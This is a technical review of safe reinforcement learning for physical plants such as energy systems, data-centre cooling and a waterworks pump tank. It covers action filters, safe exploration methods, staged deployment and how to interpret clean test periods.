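*Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) tests two simple filters in a simulated local energy system with a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, wind and solar generation, a heat store and a battery. Every 15 minutes the controller sets five of these devices. Its reward combines energy cost with the mismatch between heat production and demand. The filters require the predicted mismatch to be at most 15% of demand.

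*SafeFallback* replaces a failed proposal with the action of a backup rule, which uses the combined heat and power unit first and the boiler for the rest. *GiveSafe* instead rejects the proposal, penalizes the learner and asks for another until one passes. The published procedure doesn't limit the number of attempts, so it would loop forever in a state with no safe action. The comparison also includes OptLayer, an earlier method that takes the nearest safe action.

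Each result is an average of five training runs of 15 simulated years. The score is relative to the unfiltered learner after training, and higher is better.

| Method | Score before training | Score after | Heat mismatch before | Mismatch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 35.5% | 100% | 146.0% | 21.0% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
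| OptLayer | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

The filters helped most at the start, when an unfiltered learner acts at random. That learner needed almost two and a half simulated years to match SafeFallback's starting score.

Ceusters and colleagues claim that both of their methods satisfy hard constraints during training, but their evidence is weaker than the claim. The 15% tolerance is wide, and the reported mismatch appears to be a total over the evaluation week, which can hide a large mismatch in a single quarter-hour. The study also leaves out minimum run times and off-times, so it doesn't show how the filters would handle switching limits.

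*An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023) combines the two ideas. Its OptLayerPolicy takes the nearest safe action if the correction is small and the backup's action if it is large. Using the backup for large corrections makes sense because the nearest safe action to a very bad proposal may still be a poor one. A second version, GreyOptLayerPolicy, also refits the filter's model as new data arrive.

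| Method | Score before training | Score after 10 years | Mismatch after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup rule alone | 97.2% | – | 6.3% (no training) |
| OptLayer | 86.1% | 103.4% | 6.1% |
| SafeFallback | 95.3% | 102.8% | 9.9% |
| OptLayerPolicy | 92.4% | 103.2% | 6.2% |
| GreyOptLayerPolicy | 92.2% | 104.9% | 6.5% |

For an owner, the most useful comparison is with the backup rule, because it already works. After ten simulated years, GreyOptLayerPolicy had improved on the backup rule's combined cost by about 7%. Adding the backup to OptLayer helped only early in training: OptLayerPolicy performed better than OptLayer at the start but slightly worse at the end.

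Ceusters and colleagues also found that the learners exploited errors in the filter's model. Because producing less heat costs less, the policies moved to the edge of what the filter allowed. A model error that rarely matters under random actions can therefore matter all the time once a policy learns to exploit it. In the 2022 study, SafeFallback's mismatch rose from 7.0% to 10.1% during training for a similar reason.

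### Filters in data-centre cooling

Wang and colleagues trained a controller to set the temperature and flow of the supply air in simulated data centres every 15 minutes, with a temperature limit of 32°C. With only a penalty for overheating, the controller broke the limit more than 1,000 times in 50 days. The temperature sometimes exceeded the limit by more than 15°C, although the target was as low as 21°C.

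The Safari method first trains the policy to copy an existing safe controller. It then checks each new action with a heat-balance model and searches for the smallest correction that keeps the predicted temperature below the limit. The search takes at most 0.2 seconds.

The choice of model matters because the records contain only safe operation. A neural network trained on those records predicted badly when the learner tried unfamiliar actions, and improving it required unsafe data. The heat-balance model already contains the relevant physics, so the safe records were enough to fit it. Its average error was below 0.9°C.

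In the first 50-day test, Safari-2, the version with this model, broke the limit five times. Reward penalties, the simplex arrangement and a filter with a linear model each broke it hundreds of times. Another test used six days of computing load from a real data centre with 4,000 servers. Safari-3 also assumes that the load rises at the fastest rate seen in the first four days of the record.

| Controller | Average power (kW) | Violations | Upper quartile of violation size |
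|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.69 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Penalty in the reward | 79.48 | 3,446 | 7.13°C |
| Safari-2 | 81.27 | 42 | 1.31°C |
| Safari-3 | 82.22 | 18 | 0.73°C |

Safari-3 used 3.4% more power than the learner with only a penalty, a small increase given that it had 99% fewer violations. The 26% saving over the conventional controller is less certain evidence for learning, because that controller adjusts only the air temperature. Some of the saving may come from Safari-3 also adjusting the airflow.

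Safari-2 still allows some violations because it compares the limit with the average predicted temperature over the 15 minutes. A room that warms steadily from 30°C to 33.5°C averages 31.75°C and passes the check. Safari-3 also allows some because its worst case comes from only four days of data, and the temperature can later rise more steeply. Wang and colleagues accept that it is difficult to guarantee no violations, and suggest a standby cooling unit as a last defence. The equivalent for a waterworks is a float switch that starts a pump without the learned controller.

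### What the learner should record

If the policy proposes "all off" at 3.1 m and the filter runs NP2 instead, the learner must not record the resulting rise in the tank as the ordinary effect of "all off". The simplest correct record contains the action the plant carried out. The learner then learns about NP2 but nothing about "all off", so the policy may propose the same mistake every day.

SafeFallback stores two records. One contains the executed action with its reward *r*, and the other contains the proposed action with the reward *r* − *c*, where *c* is a penalty. Both have the same next state. The Q-values then approach

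$$Q(s,\text{all off}) = Q(s,\text{NP2}) - c$$

so the policy learns to prefer NP2. This is correct for the plant and filter together, because proposing "all off" really does lead to NP2 running. It is badly wrong for the plant alone. If someone removes the filter, the Q-values will rate emptying the tank as only *c* points worse than filling it.

GiveSafe stores the rejected action with a penalty and no change of state, so the penalty must be large. Suppose all rewards are negative, the best available action has a Q-value of −100, and γ is 0.95. With a penalty of 1, a rejected action has a value of −1 + 0.95 × (−100) = −96, which is better than −100. The penalty must exceed 5 for rejection to be worse than the best available action. Ceusters and colleagues used penalties of 40 to 50 for GiveSafe and 1 for SafeFallback.

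A mask affects the Q-learning update as well as the choice of action. If "all off" is forbidden at 3.1 m but has an untested estimate of 60, and NP2 has an estimate of 50, the ordinary update passes the 60 back to earlier states. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* prevents this by taking the maximum only over permitted actions. Its update leaves out the restriction to nearby commands, because that restriction affects only how the controller chooses its next action.

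### Whether filters make policies too cautious or dependent

A filter that plans for the worst case must sometimes block an action that would have been safe. Nikonova and colleagues concede that the best performance could in theory require an unsafe step, but they choose safety anyway. The effect on performance depends on the plant. In the cold store, the near-optimal policy calculated by Chen and colleagues starts the second compressor at the same worst-case threshold as the two simple policies, so the threshold itself wasted no energy. The waste came from running the compressor at full capacity during its compulsory hour, which used 3.5% more energy than the near-optimal policy at a cooling loss of 1% per minute and 25% more at 5%.

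Filters can also improve the final policy by removing poor actions from the search. Most of the filtered learners in the energy studies scored higher than the unfiltered one. But those scores include heat mismatch as well as cost, so they don't prove that the filters saved energy.

Dependence is the more serious charge. A policy that has always had a filter may know nothing about the states beyond it, and it may fail if a sensor fault disables the check. One reply is to train the policy to avoid forbidden actions itself. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) adds a penalty proportional to the total probability that the policy gives to invalid actions:

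$$L_{\text{inv}} = \lambda_{\text{inv}} \sum_{a\ \text{invalid}} \pi(a \mid s)$$

If the policy gives "all off" a 30% probability when a timer forbids it, the penalty is 0.3 λ_inv, and training pushes that probability towards zero. The paper argues that this penalty reduces reliance on the external mask. The mask should stay, however, because the penalty doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid forbidden actions without it.

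*Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar penalty to a power plant that stores energy by pumping water uphill. Its filters correct commitments that would break the storage limits or the machines' operating range. During training, the learner loses reward in proportion to the size of the corrections in megawatts. The final evaluation omits this penalty and counts only the money earned.

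The plant must also end each day with a set amount of stored energy. To reach that target exactly, a rule overrides the policy's commitment for the last hour, but this works only if one hour of pumping or generation is enough. A further penalty therefore trains the policy to be close to the target by the start of that hour. At Worms, a penalty on the filter's corrections could likewise train the policy to fill the tank before the morning peak, while several safe actions are still available to the filter.

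## Extending the known safe region step by step

A filter passes only the actions that its model can show to be safe, so a cautious model keeps the policy close to conditions the plant has already met. The owner can widen that range by testing in small steps:

1. Start from a region in which the plant is known to stay within its limits.
2. Predict what would happen just outside it, with a stated uncertainty for each prediction.
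3. Keep only the tests whose pessimistic prediction respects every limit and after which the plant can return to the region.
4. Run one of these tests, update the model with the result, and repeat.

At Worms, a sensible test is a whole pump run, such as one in which NP2 starts 25 minutes later than usual. The run counts as a return to the known safe region only if it leaves enough water in the tank and enough switches in the daily budget for the usual schedule to resume.

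### Exploring a gas turbine by levels

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, set out most of this procedure for a simulated gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. The controller can change the fuel *f*, which lies between 0 and 1, by 0.05 per step. The humming *h* and the reward *r* follow from it:

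$$h_{t+1} = \max\Big(2f_{t+1}h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\Big), \qquad r_t = 4f_{t+1}^2 - \Big(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\Big)^2$$

A reward below −1 counts as damage. Humming grows at every step while *f* is above 0.5, so a state can have a high reward even when damage is already unavoidable. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 1, the reward is 3.2. Even if the controller then cuts the fuel at every step, the humming reaches 8.9 after six steps and the reward falls to −1.65. The same is true of the Worms tank when it holds 3.6 m at the start of the morning peak: its state looks good, but it can no longer be kept safe.

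Hans and colleagues therefore judge an action by what follows it. Their *safety function* estimates the lowest reward that would ever occur if the controller took the action and then handed over to a backup controller. The controller learns this function from its own earlier trials. In their main test, the backup is a rule that raises the fuel at or below 0.4 and lowers it above 0.4.

The controller explores level by level, beginning with the starting state at level 0. A state it discovers through a trial gets a level one higher than the state where the trial began, and a state it discovers while the backup is in charge keeps the previous level. The controller tries every action rated safe at one level before moving to the next, so the explored area grows gradually.

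Neither experiment caused damage, and the data were good enough to learn a policy with the best possible average reward, 1.166. The second experiment used a backup controller learned from 324 recorded steps instead of the hand-written one. The learned backup was less safe, so the safety function ruled out actions unnecessarily early and the controller explored a smaller area. A utility with a poor backup controller would face the same restriction.

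The safety function gives a single number with no estimate of its error. Hans and colleagues describe that error as an open question, and they had not yet tested the method on a real turbine.

### A prediction with an error band

*Gaussian-process regression* supplies the missing error estimate. It predicts a quantity from past measurements and attaches a standard deviation to every prediction. The method assumes that similar inputs give similar results, and a formula called the kernel states how quickly the similarity fades with distance. A common choice is

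$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

where *s* is the standard deviation before any measurement and ℓ is the length scale. After one exact measurement, the standard deviation at a distance Δ from it is

$$\sigma(\Delta) = s\,\sqrt{1 - e^{-\Delta^2/\ell^2}}$$

It is zero at the measured point and rises towards *s* far away.

Suppose the utility has tested a morning run of NP2 that starts at 4:00, and wants to predict the day's lowest tank level for later starts. Let *s* be 0.5 m and ℓ be 60 minutes. The standard deviation is then 0.2 m for a start at 4:25 and 0.4 m for a start at 5:00. If the model predicts a lowest level of 3.6 m for both, a rule that subtracts two standard deviations gives different answers:

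| Start of run | Predicted lowest level | Standard deviation | Pessimistic level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:25 | 3.6 m | 0.2 m | 3.2 m | Accept |
| 5:00 | 3.6 m | 0.4 m | 2.8 m | Refuse |

The utility runs the 4:25 test. If the result leaves the prediction for 5:00 at 3.6 m, the two measurements together reduce that prediction's standard deviation to 0.17 m. The pessimistic level rises to 3.26 m, and the utility can try 5:00 next, provided that the highest predicted level plus its margin also stays below overflow.

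### How the error band can be wrong

All the numbers above depend on the length scale assumed for how the lowest level varies with start time. If the true value is 30 minutes, the standard deviation at 4:25 is 0.35 m and the pessimistic level is 2.89 m, so the accepted test was unsafe by the utility's rule.

Two standard deviations are also too few for a long series of tests. A test whose pessimistic level lies exactly on the floor has a 2.3% chance of falling below it, so 100 independent tests of this kind have a 90% chance of at least one violation. Keeping the total chance at 1% would require a margin of about 3.7 standard deviations for each test, which puts the 4:25 start at 2.86 m. Candelieri and colleagues found that even six standard deviations were too few for a heated house when the model's uncertainty estimate was wrong.

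On a waterworks, noise can be real variation in the tank level, whereas the usual theory treats it as measurement error that leaves the true value unaffected. If town demand makes the lowest level vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the tank will go lower on some days. Combining this with the model's standard deviation of 0.2 m gives 0.36 m, which lowers the pessimistic level for 4:25 to 2.88 m.

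A burst pipe violates the assumptions. The time and tank level look normal, so the predicted band stays narrow while the water drains far faster than the model predicts. A new demand pattern, such as a factory that starts drawing water at night, has the same effect if demand isn't an input to the model. If demand is an input, the band widens for the unfamiliar values and the rule correctly blocks the tests. The utility should also suspend testing whenever a measured level falls outside its predicted band, because that is evidence that the band is wrong.

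*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) addresses gradual change by modelling safety as a function of state and time. Each new state must still be safe, be reachable from the previous safe set, and have at least one safe action. Such a model can follow a seasonal drift in demand, but a smooth function of time cannot predict exactly when a main will burst.

Sometimes the uncertainty band is so wide that no action passes the pessimistic test, and most methods then switch to a backup controller. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) instead take the action with the best optimistic prediction, measure its effect, and repeat until some action passes. They prove that this keeps the system safe with high probability if a safe action always exists with some margin and measurements come quickly enough.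 They tested the method in simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter. It looks unsuitable for fixed-speed pumps, because each wrong guess could start a motor that must then run for an hour.

### Letting safe points vouch for their neighbours

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined the error band with a proof about the whole process. In their example, a rover explores unknown terrain. It knows where each move leads but not whether the ground there is safe. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, accepts a state *s* if some state *s′* that it has already accepted satisfies

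$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

Here *l* is the lower end of the error band, *h* is the safety limit, *d* is the distance between the two states, and *L* is the maximum rate at which the safety measure can change with distance. At Worms, if the lower end of the band for a 4:00 start is 3.5 m and the lowest level can change by at most 1 m for each hour the start time shifts, then every start within 30 minutes of 4:00 is safe.

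SafeMDP also requires that the rover can reach the new state in one step from the accepted region and return through accepted states. Of the states that qualify, it considers only those where a good result would certify more states as safe, and it takes the shortest safe path to the one with the widest error band.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe state and eventually identifies, to a chosen accuracy, every state it can safely reach. The method needs a connected set of safe starting states but no backup controller. The proof assumes that the safety measure is smooth and that the result of each move is known exactly.

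At a waterworks, by contrast, engineers know the tank level must not fall below 3 m, but they can't predict exactly what it will be an hour after a pump stops.

### Improving the region and the model together

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, deal with this kind of uncertainty. Their model lists every next state that each action might lead to. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs for which all those possible next states respect the limits and again offer an action within the zone. The method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), repeats these steps:

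1. Compute the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Try every state-action pair in the zone and record the actual next state.
3. Delete from the model every possible next state that conflicts with the records, given a limit *L* on how sharply the plant's response can change.
4. Stop when neither the zone nor the model changes.

A tank shows how data from inside the zone extend it. Suppose the model allows these outcomes after an hour with all pumps off, at the same town demand:

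| Starting level | Possible levels before the test | After a test from 3.8 m ends at 3.35 m, with *L* = 1 | Same test, with *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 m | 3.1 to 3.5 m | 3.35 m | 3.35 m |
| 3.6 m | 2.9 to 3.3 m | 3.15 to 3.3 m | 2.95 to 3.3 m |

Before the test, the controller is not allowed to stop the pumps at 3.6 m, because the level could fall to 2.9 m. With *L* at 1, two starting levels 0.2 m apart lead to levels at most 0.2 m apart. After the test, a start at 3.6 m therefore can't end below 3.15 m, and the zone grows to include it, provided a pump can run from there. With *L* at 2, the resulting levels could be up to 0.4 m apart, so the same test isn't enough to add 3.6 m to the zone.

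Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model's uncertainty never grows. With finitely many states and actions, the process must end at an *equilibrium*, where expanding the zone would require a better model, which would in turn require data from a larger zone. The guarantee requires that the original model includes the true next state for every action, and that *L* is at least as large as the plant's true value. The final zone can be smaller than the truly safe one.

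SEE had no recorded violations in tests on three small simulated tasks: a pendulum, a sliding object and a unicycle. An exact model gives the largest safe zone for the first two, and the paper gives a comparable figure for the unicycle.

| Task | Rounds until nothing changed | Share of the largest safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Object sliding along a line | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

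The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yang and colleagues built each starting model by drawing a range around the true next state, which guaranteed that the main assumption held. For the first two tasks, they also gave SEE an exact model near the resting point. Without it, SEE found only 0.04% of the safe zone for the sliding object.

The results are also very sensitive to *L*. The true value for the sliding object is 1.73. With an estimate of 1.90, SEE still found the whole zone, but with 2.00 it found 1% of it. An engineer who adds a 16% safety margin could therefore get almost no exploration. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the method finds a reasonable zone, without going below the true value. In a real plant nobody knows the true value, so this advice encourages the engineer to keep lowering the estimate until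 exploration works, whether or not it is still safe.

Computation limits the method too. The running time of the practical version can grow with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. The discrete Worms model described earlier, with its 60-minute timer, has about a million pairs, which gives about 10¹⁸ when cubed, before counting the possible next states. Yang and colleagues propose neural networks for larger systems but do not test them in their paper.

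### A heat pump on a test bench

*Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2025) provides evidence from physical equipment, the cooling system of a battery electric car. The study adjusts one setpoint, the *subcooling*, which is how far the liquid refrigerant has cooled below its condensing temperature. A higher setting increases cooling but raises the pressure after the compressor, which must stay below a limit.

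Here the Gaussian process predicts efficiency, not pressure, so its error band helps choose useful tests but doesn't ensure that they are safe. To keep them safe, the method uses a barrier function that rises steeply as the measured pressure nears its limit. Beyond the highest setting tried so far, the size of the next step is inversely proportional to the barrier value, so the steps shrink near the limit. The method needs no prior model of the system, but it requires a safe starting setting and a pressure that always moves in the same direction as the setting.

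In simulation, the method needed 18 tests of about five minutes each and stayed within the limit. Choosing settings at random took 25 tests, and always choosing the most uncertain setting took 22. Both exceeded the limit. The most efficient setting was 24 K, but the method stopped at 23.7 K because of its safety margin.

*Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2026) reports results from a real car in a climate chamber. Every run started at 15 K and finished after seven or eight tests. The comparison controller looks up its setpoint in a table engineers prepared in advance.

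| Outside air | Pressure limit | Best setting | Learned setting | Efficiency against best, learned | Efficiency against best, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35°C, 10% humidity | 1,900 kPa | 14.4 K | 14.8 K | +0.4% | −2% |
| 35°C, 10% humidity | 2,100 kPa | 14.4 K | 15.3 K | −2% | −2% |
| 40°C, 30% humidity | 2,300 kPa | 16.0 K | 15.15 K | −1.3% | −0.44% |

The learner came within 2% of the best efficiency each time and kept the pressure within its limit. But the conventional table also came within 2%, and the starting setting was already close to the best one. In the second run, the learner finished further from the best setting than it had started. The bench results therefore show that the tests were quick and safe, but give little evidence that they improved the heat pump.

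The experiments also did little to test the safety mechanism. In the first run, the highest setting tried was 18 K, below the 21.2 K at which the pressure limit is reached. To find the true optimum for comparison, the researchers measured settings from 3 K to 30 K, including some beyond the pressure limit, and they used those measurements to set the Gaussian process's parameters. An owner who must never exceed the limit could not collect such data.

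Garg and colleagues calculate that their method cuts total calibration time by 69%, mainly because engineers no longer have to build and tune a detailed model. That saving could matter for larger plants. The method might suit a chiller's water-temperature setpoint, because the temperature settles after each change and has little effect on later tests. It does not suit the Worms tank, where each run changes the starting level for the next. The bench tests covered one setpoint and one pressure limit in steady conditions, and none required starting or stopping a machine.

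### Getting more from each switch

None of these studies counts equipment switches. SafeMDP goes to the most uncertain useful state regardless of how much switching that requires, and Turchetta and colleagues expect far more moves than measurements. The calculations and suggestions for Worms below are therefore inferences.

The order of the tests can greatly affect how many switches they require. With tank levels from 3 m to 10 m in centimetre steps and five pump settings, SEE would have to try 3,505 combinations for a single level of demand. In random order, the setting would change about 2,800 times, causing about 4,500 switches, which would take 560 days at eight a day. But when a pump fills the tank, the water passes through every level in turn. If each pump fills the tank once, and the tank drains with all pumps off in between, the same combinations need only eight switches. At half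 a metre an hour in each direction, this would take less than five days. The controller would have to stop each run at the edge of the region certified so far, so covering the full range would take several rounds.

Tests of different pumps can also share switches. Suppose NP2 is running and the utility wants to compare it with the other three:

| Plan | Extra switches |
|---|---|
| Interrupt NP2 three times, once for each other pump | 12 |
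| Interrupt NP2 once and run the other three in succession | 8 |
| On three separate days, use another pump for a run planned for NP2 | 0 |

The last plan adds no switches because the other pump starts and stops in place of NP2. It takes three days, and demand varies from day to day, so the model needs demand as an input. The other pump may also have to run for a longer or shorter time to move the same amount of water.

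A practical order is to first modify runs the policy has already planned, then use long runs that cover many levels, and only then add extra switches. The designer can rank tests that need extra switches by their expected reduction in uncertainty per switch. SafeMDP's path search can likewise minimise switches instead of steps, since any path through accepted states is equally safe under its assumptions.

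Combining several tests in one run must not weaken the safety check. If a pump has to run for an hour after it starts, the utility must certify that the whole hour is safe before starting it. Measurements from one run are weaker evidence than the same number of measurements from different days.

### Safe regions with a gap between them

Expanding the safe region in small steps cannot reach safe settings that lie beyond unsafe ones. Suppose the Worms tank stays within its limits if the main pump run starts at about 2:00 or about 14:00, but its water level falls below 3 m if the run starts at 8:00 or 20:00. A utility that begins at 2:00 and moves the start by ten minutes at a time will stop at the edges of the safe range around 2:00. It will never try 14:00, even if starting then would use much less electricity.

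SafeMDP is designed to move only through accepted states, so it cannot reach a safe region that is disconnected from its starting point. The condition Yang and colleagues prove for enlarging a zone allows a separate region in theory, but they expect exploration to stay in the connected part where it began. They note that reaching another part requires restarting inside it. Garg and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that pressure always rises with the setpoint, which leaves a single safe range. A variable-speed pump that vibrates dangerously between 60% and 70% of full speed would break that assumption.

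Crossing a gap requires evidence from outside the method. At Worms, hydraulic specialists could check the 14:00 schedule with a validated model, and experienced operators could then run it by hand for a few days. If the tank level stays within its limits, the data from those days provide a second starting region. The changeover day needs a separate check, because operation that day matches neither schedule and the tank could run low even though both schedules are safe.

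## Testing the controller and putting it into service

A utility can rehearse a changeover day, a heatwave or a failed pump many times before a learned controller starts a real motor. The usual order is to replay old records, run the controller in a simulator, let it advise the operators, and only then give it control, at first within narrow bounds.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for a controller of cooling valves in hotels and distinguishes what each test can show. Simulation shows only how the policy behaves in the simulator. Replay compares the policy with the records, and advice mode tests only the advice. Live control is the first test that shows how the policy affects the building.

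A plan for Worms could look like this, with durations and margins that the owner would adjust:

| Stage | What the controller may do | Needed before the next stage | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | Receive a year of past readings | Timers and switch counts match the records, and predicted effects have the right sign | A mismatch or a crash |
| 2. Simulator | Run simulated pumps through disturbed demand and device failures | No avoidable limit violation, and no more switching than the operators | A violation that another permitted action would have prevented |
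| 3. Advice | Show proposals to the operators | A month in which engineers can explain every large disagreement | Readings outside the range of the training data |
| 4. Narrow control | Move a planned pump run by up to 30 minutes, with the tank between 4 m and 9 m | 90 days without a violation, few filter interventions, and no rise in energy use | A violation, too many switches, or repeated filter interventions |
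| 5. Wider control | Choose pumps and run times, and later make one planned trial a day | Regular reviews in every season | The same events, and any new pump, sensor calibration or software change |

### Replay and simulation

In a replay, the software feeds recorded readings to the controller and logs what the controller would have done. At the hotels, the replay uses the same code as live operation, so it also tests the software. Ali and colleagues replayed 60 days of readings in two and a half days. The first version of their nightly learner chose valve settings 49 to 90 percentage points away from the existing policy's, and they corrected it before using it in a building.

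A model can predict old records well and still be wrong about the effects of actions. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for chiller plants. Their early model's predictions often did not depend on the actions at all, yet they matched the records well because the old controller had hardly varied its actions. Luo and colleagues therefore changed one action at a time in a recorded state and compared the predicted effect with what engineers expected. The average error on these tests became their main criterion for releasing a new model. At Worms, one such test would check that the Q-value of "all off" drops as the tank approaches 3 m.

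The Worms simulator runs on recorded demand, so the designer has to edit the records to create disturbances. Useful changes include raising consumption by 30%, moving the morning peak an hour earlier, and adding the flow from a burst main. The designer then adds device failures, such as a pump that doesn't start, a level reading that freezes, or a controller that restarts during a pump run. Each disturbance should occur at many times of day and at many tank levels.

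The simulation should also run from one day to the next without resetting the tank, as in Donâncio and colleagues' simulator. Candelieri and colleagues tested a tank controller that stayed within its limits when each day was run separately but needed a wider margin when it ran continuously.

The simulator needs checking first. Ali and colleagues built a simulator from building records, and valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions on 26 of its 45 units. It had partly learned that valves tend to be open when rooms are hot, instead of learning that opening a valve cools a room. The Worms simulator calculates flows from hydraulics, which makes this error less likely.

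### Advice without control

In advice mode, also called shadow mode, the controller receives live readings but its proposals go only to a log or a screen. Ali and colleagues have run their controller this way on 104 hotel units since 19 September 2026. The early results revealed several problems. On one type of unit, the controller jumped between extreme settings. The fans on those units were off in 23% of readings, although the training data showed them always on. Energy use could not yet be calculated because a meter was broken.

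Advice mode can't show how the controller would manage the tank, because the operators' actions determine the level. A policy that would slowly drain the tank could go unnoticed because the operators refill it every day. Switch counts are also unreliable. If the operators run NP2 for three hours while the policy recommends NP3, the log contains 180 proposals to change pumps, although the policy would have changed only once. The utility should therefore run a simulated tank alongside the real one, using the same live demand but following the advice. If the simulator is accurate, the simulated level and switch counts show what would have happened under the policy.

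### Control within narrow bounds

At first, the controller should have so little authority that a bad choice does little harm. For example, moving a pump run by 30 minutes adds no switches and changes the water level in the Worms tank by 25 cm at a net flow of 800 cubic metres an hour. The controller can choose among pumps later, and deliberate exploration comes after that.

Control should return to the ordinary control system automatically, but only a person should be able to restore the learned controller. In Luo and colleagues' setup, the ordinary system took over if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action, and an operator had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume.

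The hotel software can also promote a controller automatically from advising to controlling, after at least five hours of advice with a predicted violation rate below 40%. It withdraws control if the measured rate reaches 60%. These thresholds may suit room comfort, where a violation means a slightly warm room, but they would be far too loose for a minimum tank level.

If a controller keeps learning after its acceptance test, the policy in service is no longer the one that passed. Luo and colleagues, for example, retrained their controller every day. The utility could freeze the policy during each acceptance test and put every update through replay and simulation before using it. The filter and its limits should stay fixed throughout.

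### What to measure

Since wear during training is permanent, measurement should start with the first action on a real pump. Five groups of measurements cover most of what an owner needs:

- **Switches per device per day.** The count should come from the motor's contacts, not the controller's commands, so that it covers every start and stop.
- **Shortest interval between switches of the same device.** A daily count doesn't show whether the starts came in quick succession.
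- **Number, depth and duration of state-limit violations.** Sixty one-minute dips to 2.99 m and one unbroken hour that reaches 2.75 m both add up to an hour below the floor.
- **Filter interventions.** The log should record the proposed action, the action carried out and the rule that blocked the proposal.
- **Energy use against a matched baseline.** The comparison should use similar weather, demand and stored water.

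Matching hours under the old controller with similar hours under the new one is harder for a tank than for a chiller. In their chiller test, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the two controllers, discarded the first two hours after each handover, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. A test on the Worms tank would need to discard more than two hours after each handover.

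Suppose the learned controller and the operators run the pumps on alternate days in a town that uses 14,400 cubic metres of water a day. On each of its days, the controller pumps 12,800 cubic metres and leaves the tank 1 m lower than it began, so the operators must pump 16,000 the next day to refill it. The controller appears to save 20% of the energy, even if both use the same energy per cubic metre. Alternating by week reduces this false saving to about 3%, and correcting for the change in stored water removes most of the rest.

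### How averages hide bad days

The table below compares two invented policies over 30 days. The first behaves the same every day. The second makes 4 switches and keeps the tank above 4.05 m on 29 days, but fails badly on the other day.

| Measure | Steady policy | Policy with one bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Average switches per day | 8 | 8 |
| 95th percentile of daily switches | 8 | 4 |
| Most switches in one day | 8 | 124 |
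| Average of the daily lowest levels | 4.00 m | 4.00 m |
| Lowest level of the month | 4.00 m | 2.55 m |

The averages are identical, and the dangerous policy looks better at the 95th percentile. An acceptance report should therefore include the worst day and a minute-by-minute record of it. The published switching figures for the Worms operators are monthly averages of daily counts, so the utility has to check the one-minute records to find the operators' busiest day and shortest interval.

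Averaging over locations causes the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* scores pressure by the share of network points within the permitted range, with a weight of one half. In a network with 100 points, losing pressure at one point lowers the score by 0.005. A rise of 0.016 in the pump-efficiency term, which has a maximum of 1, offsets this. A slight shortfall in pressure also lowers the score as much as a complete loss.

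### What a clean test period proves

Suppose the controller has an unknown probability *p* of breaking a limit on any given day, and the days are independent. The chance of *n* days without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest daily rate that the test hasn't ruled out with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

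After 30 days without a violation, the upper bound on the share of days with violations is about 10%. After a year without one, it is 0.8%, which still allows three days with violations a year. It would take three years without a violation to show that they happen on less than one day a year. If one violation occurs during the test, the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.7, so the bound after a year is 1.3%.

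Real days are not independent, because a hot or dry spell lasts for several days. A rough correction for a correlation of ρ between successive days is

$$n' = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

where *n′* is the equivalent number of independent days. Ali and colleagues use a correlation of 0.70 when they plan their energy measurements. At that value, a year is worth only 64 independent days, and the bound rises from 0.8% to almost 5%. The correction is designed for averages, so it is only a guide for rare violations.

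Seasons weaken the result further, because a clean February is almost no evidence of how the controller will handle a July heatwave. If the tank is under real strain on only 30 days a year, a clean year gives a bound of 10% for those days, the same as one month of testing.

Restarting the test after each failure also makes it easier to pass. A controller with a true violation rate of 5% a day has a 21% chance of completing 30 days without a violation. If the team makes a fix that has no effect after each failure and tries again, the controller has a 70% chance of passing within five attempts. The owner should set the length of the test in advance, count the failed attempts, and require an explanation for each violation.

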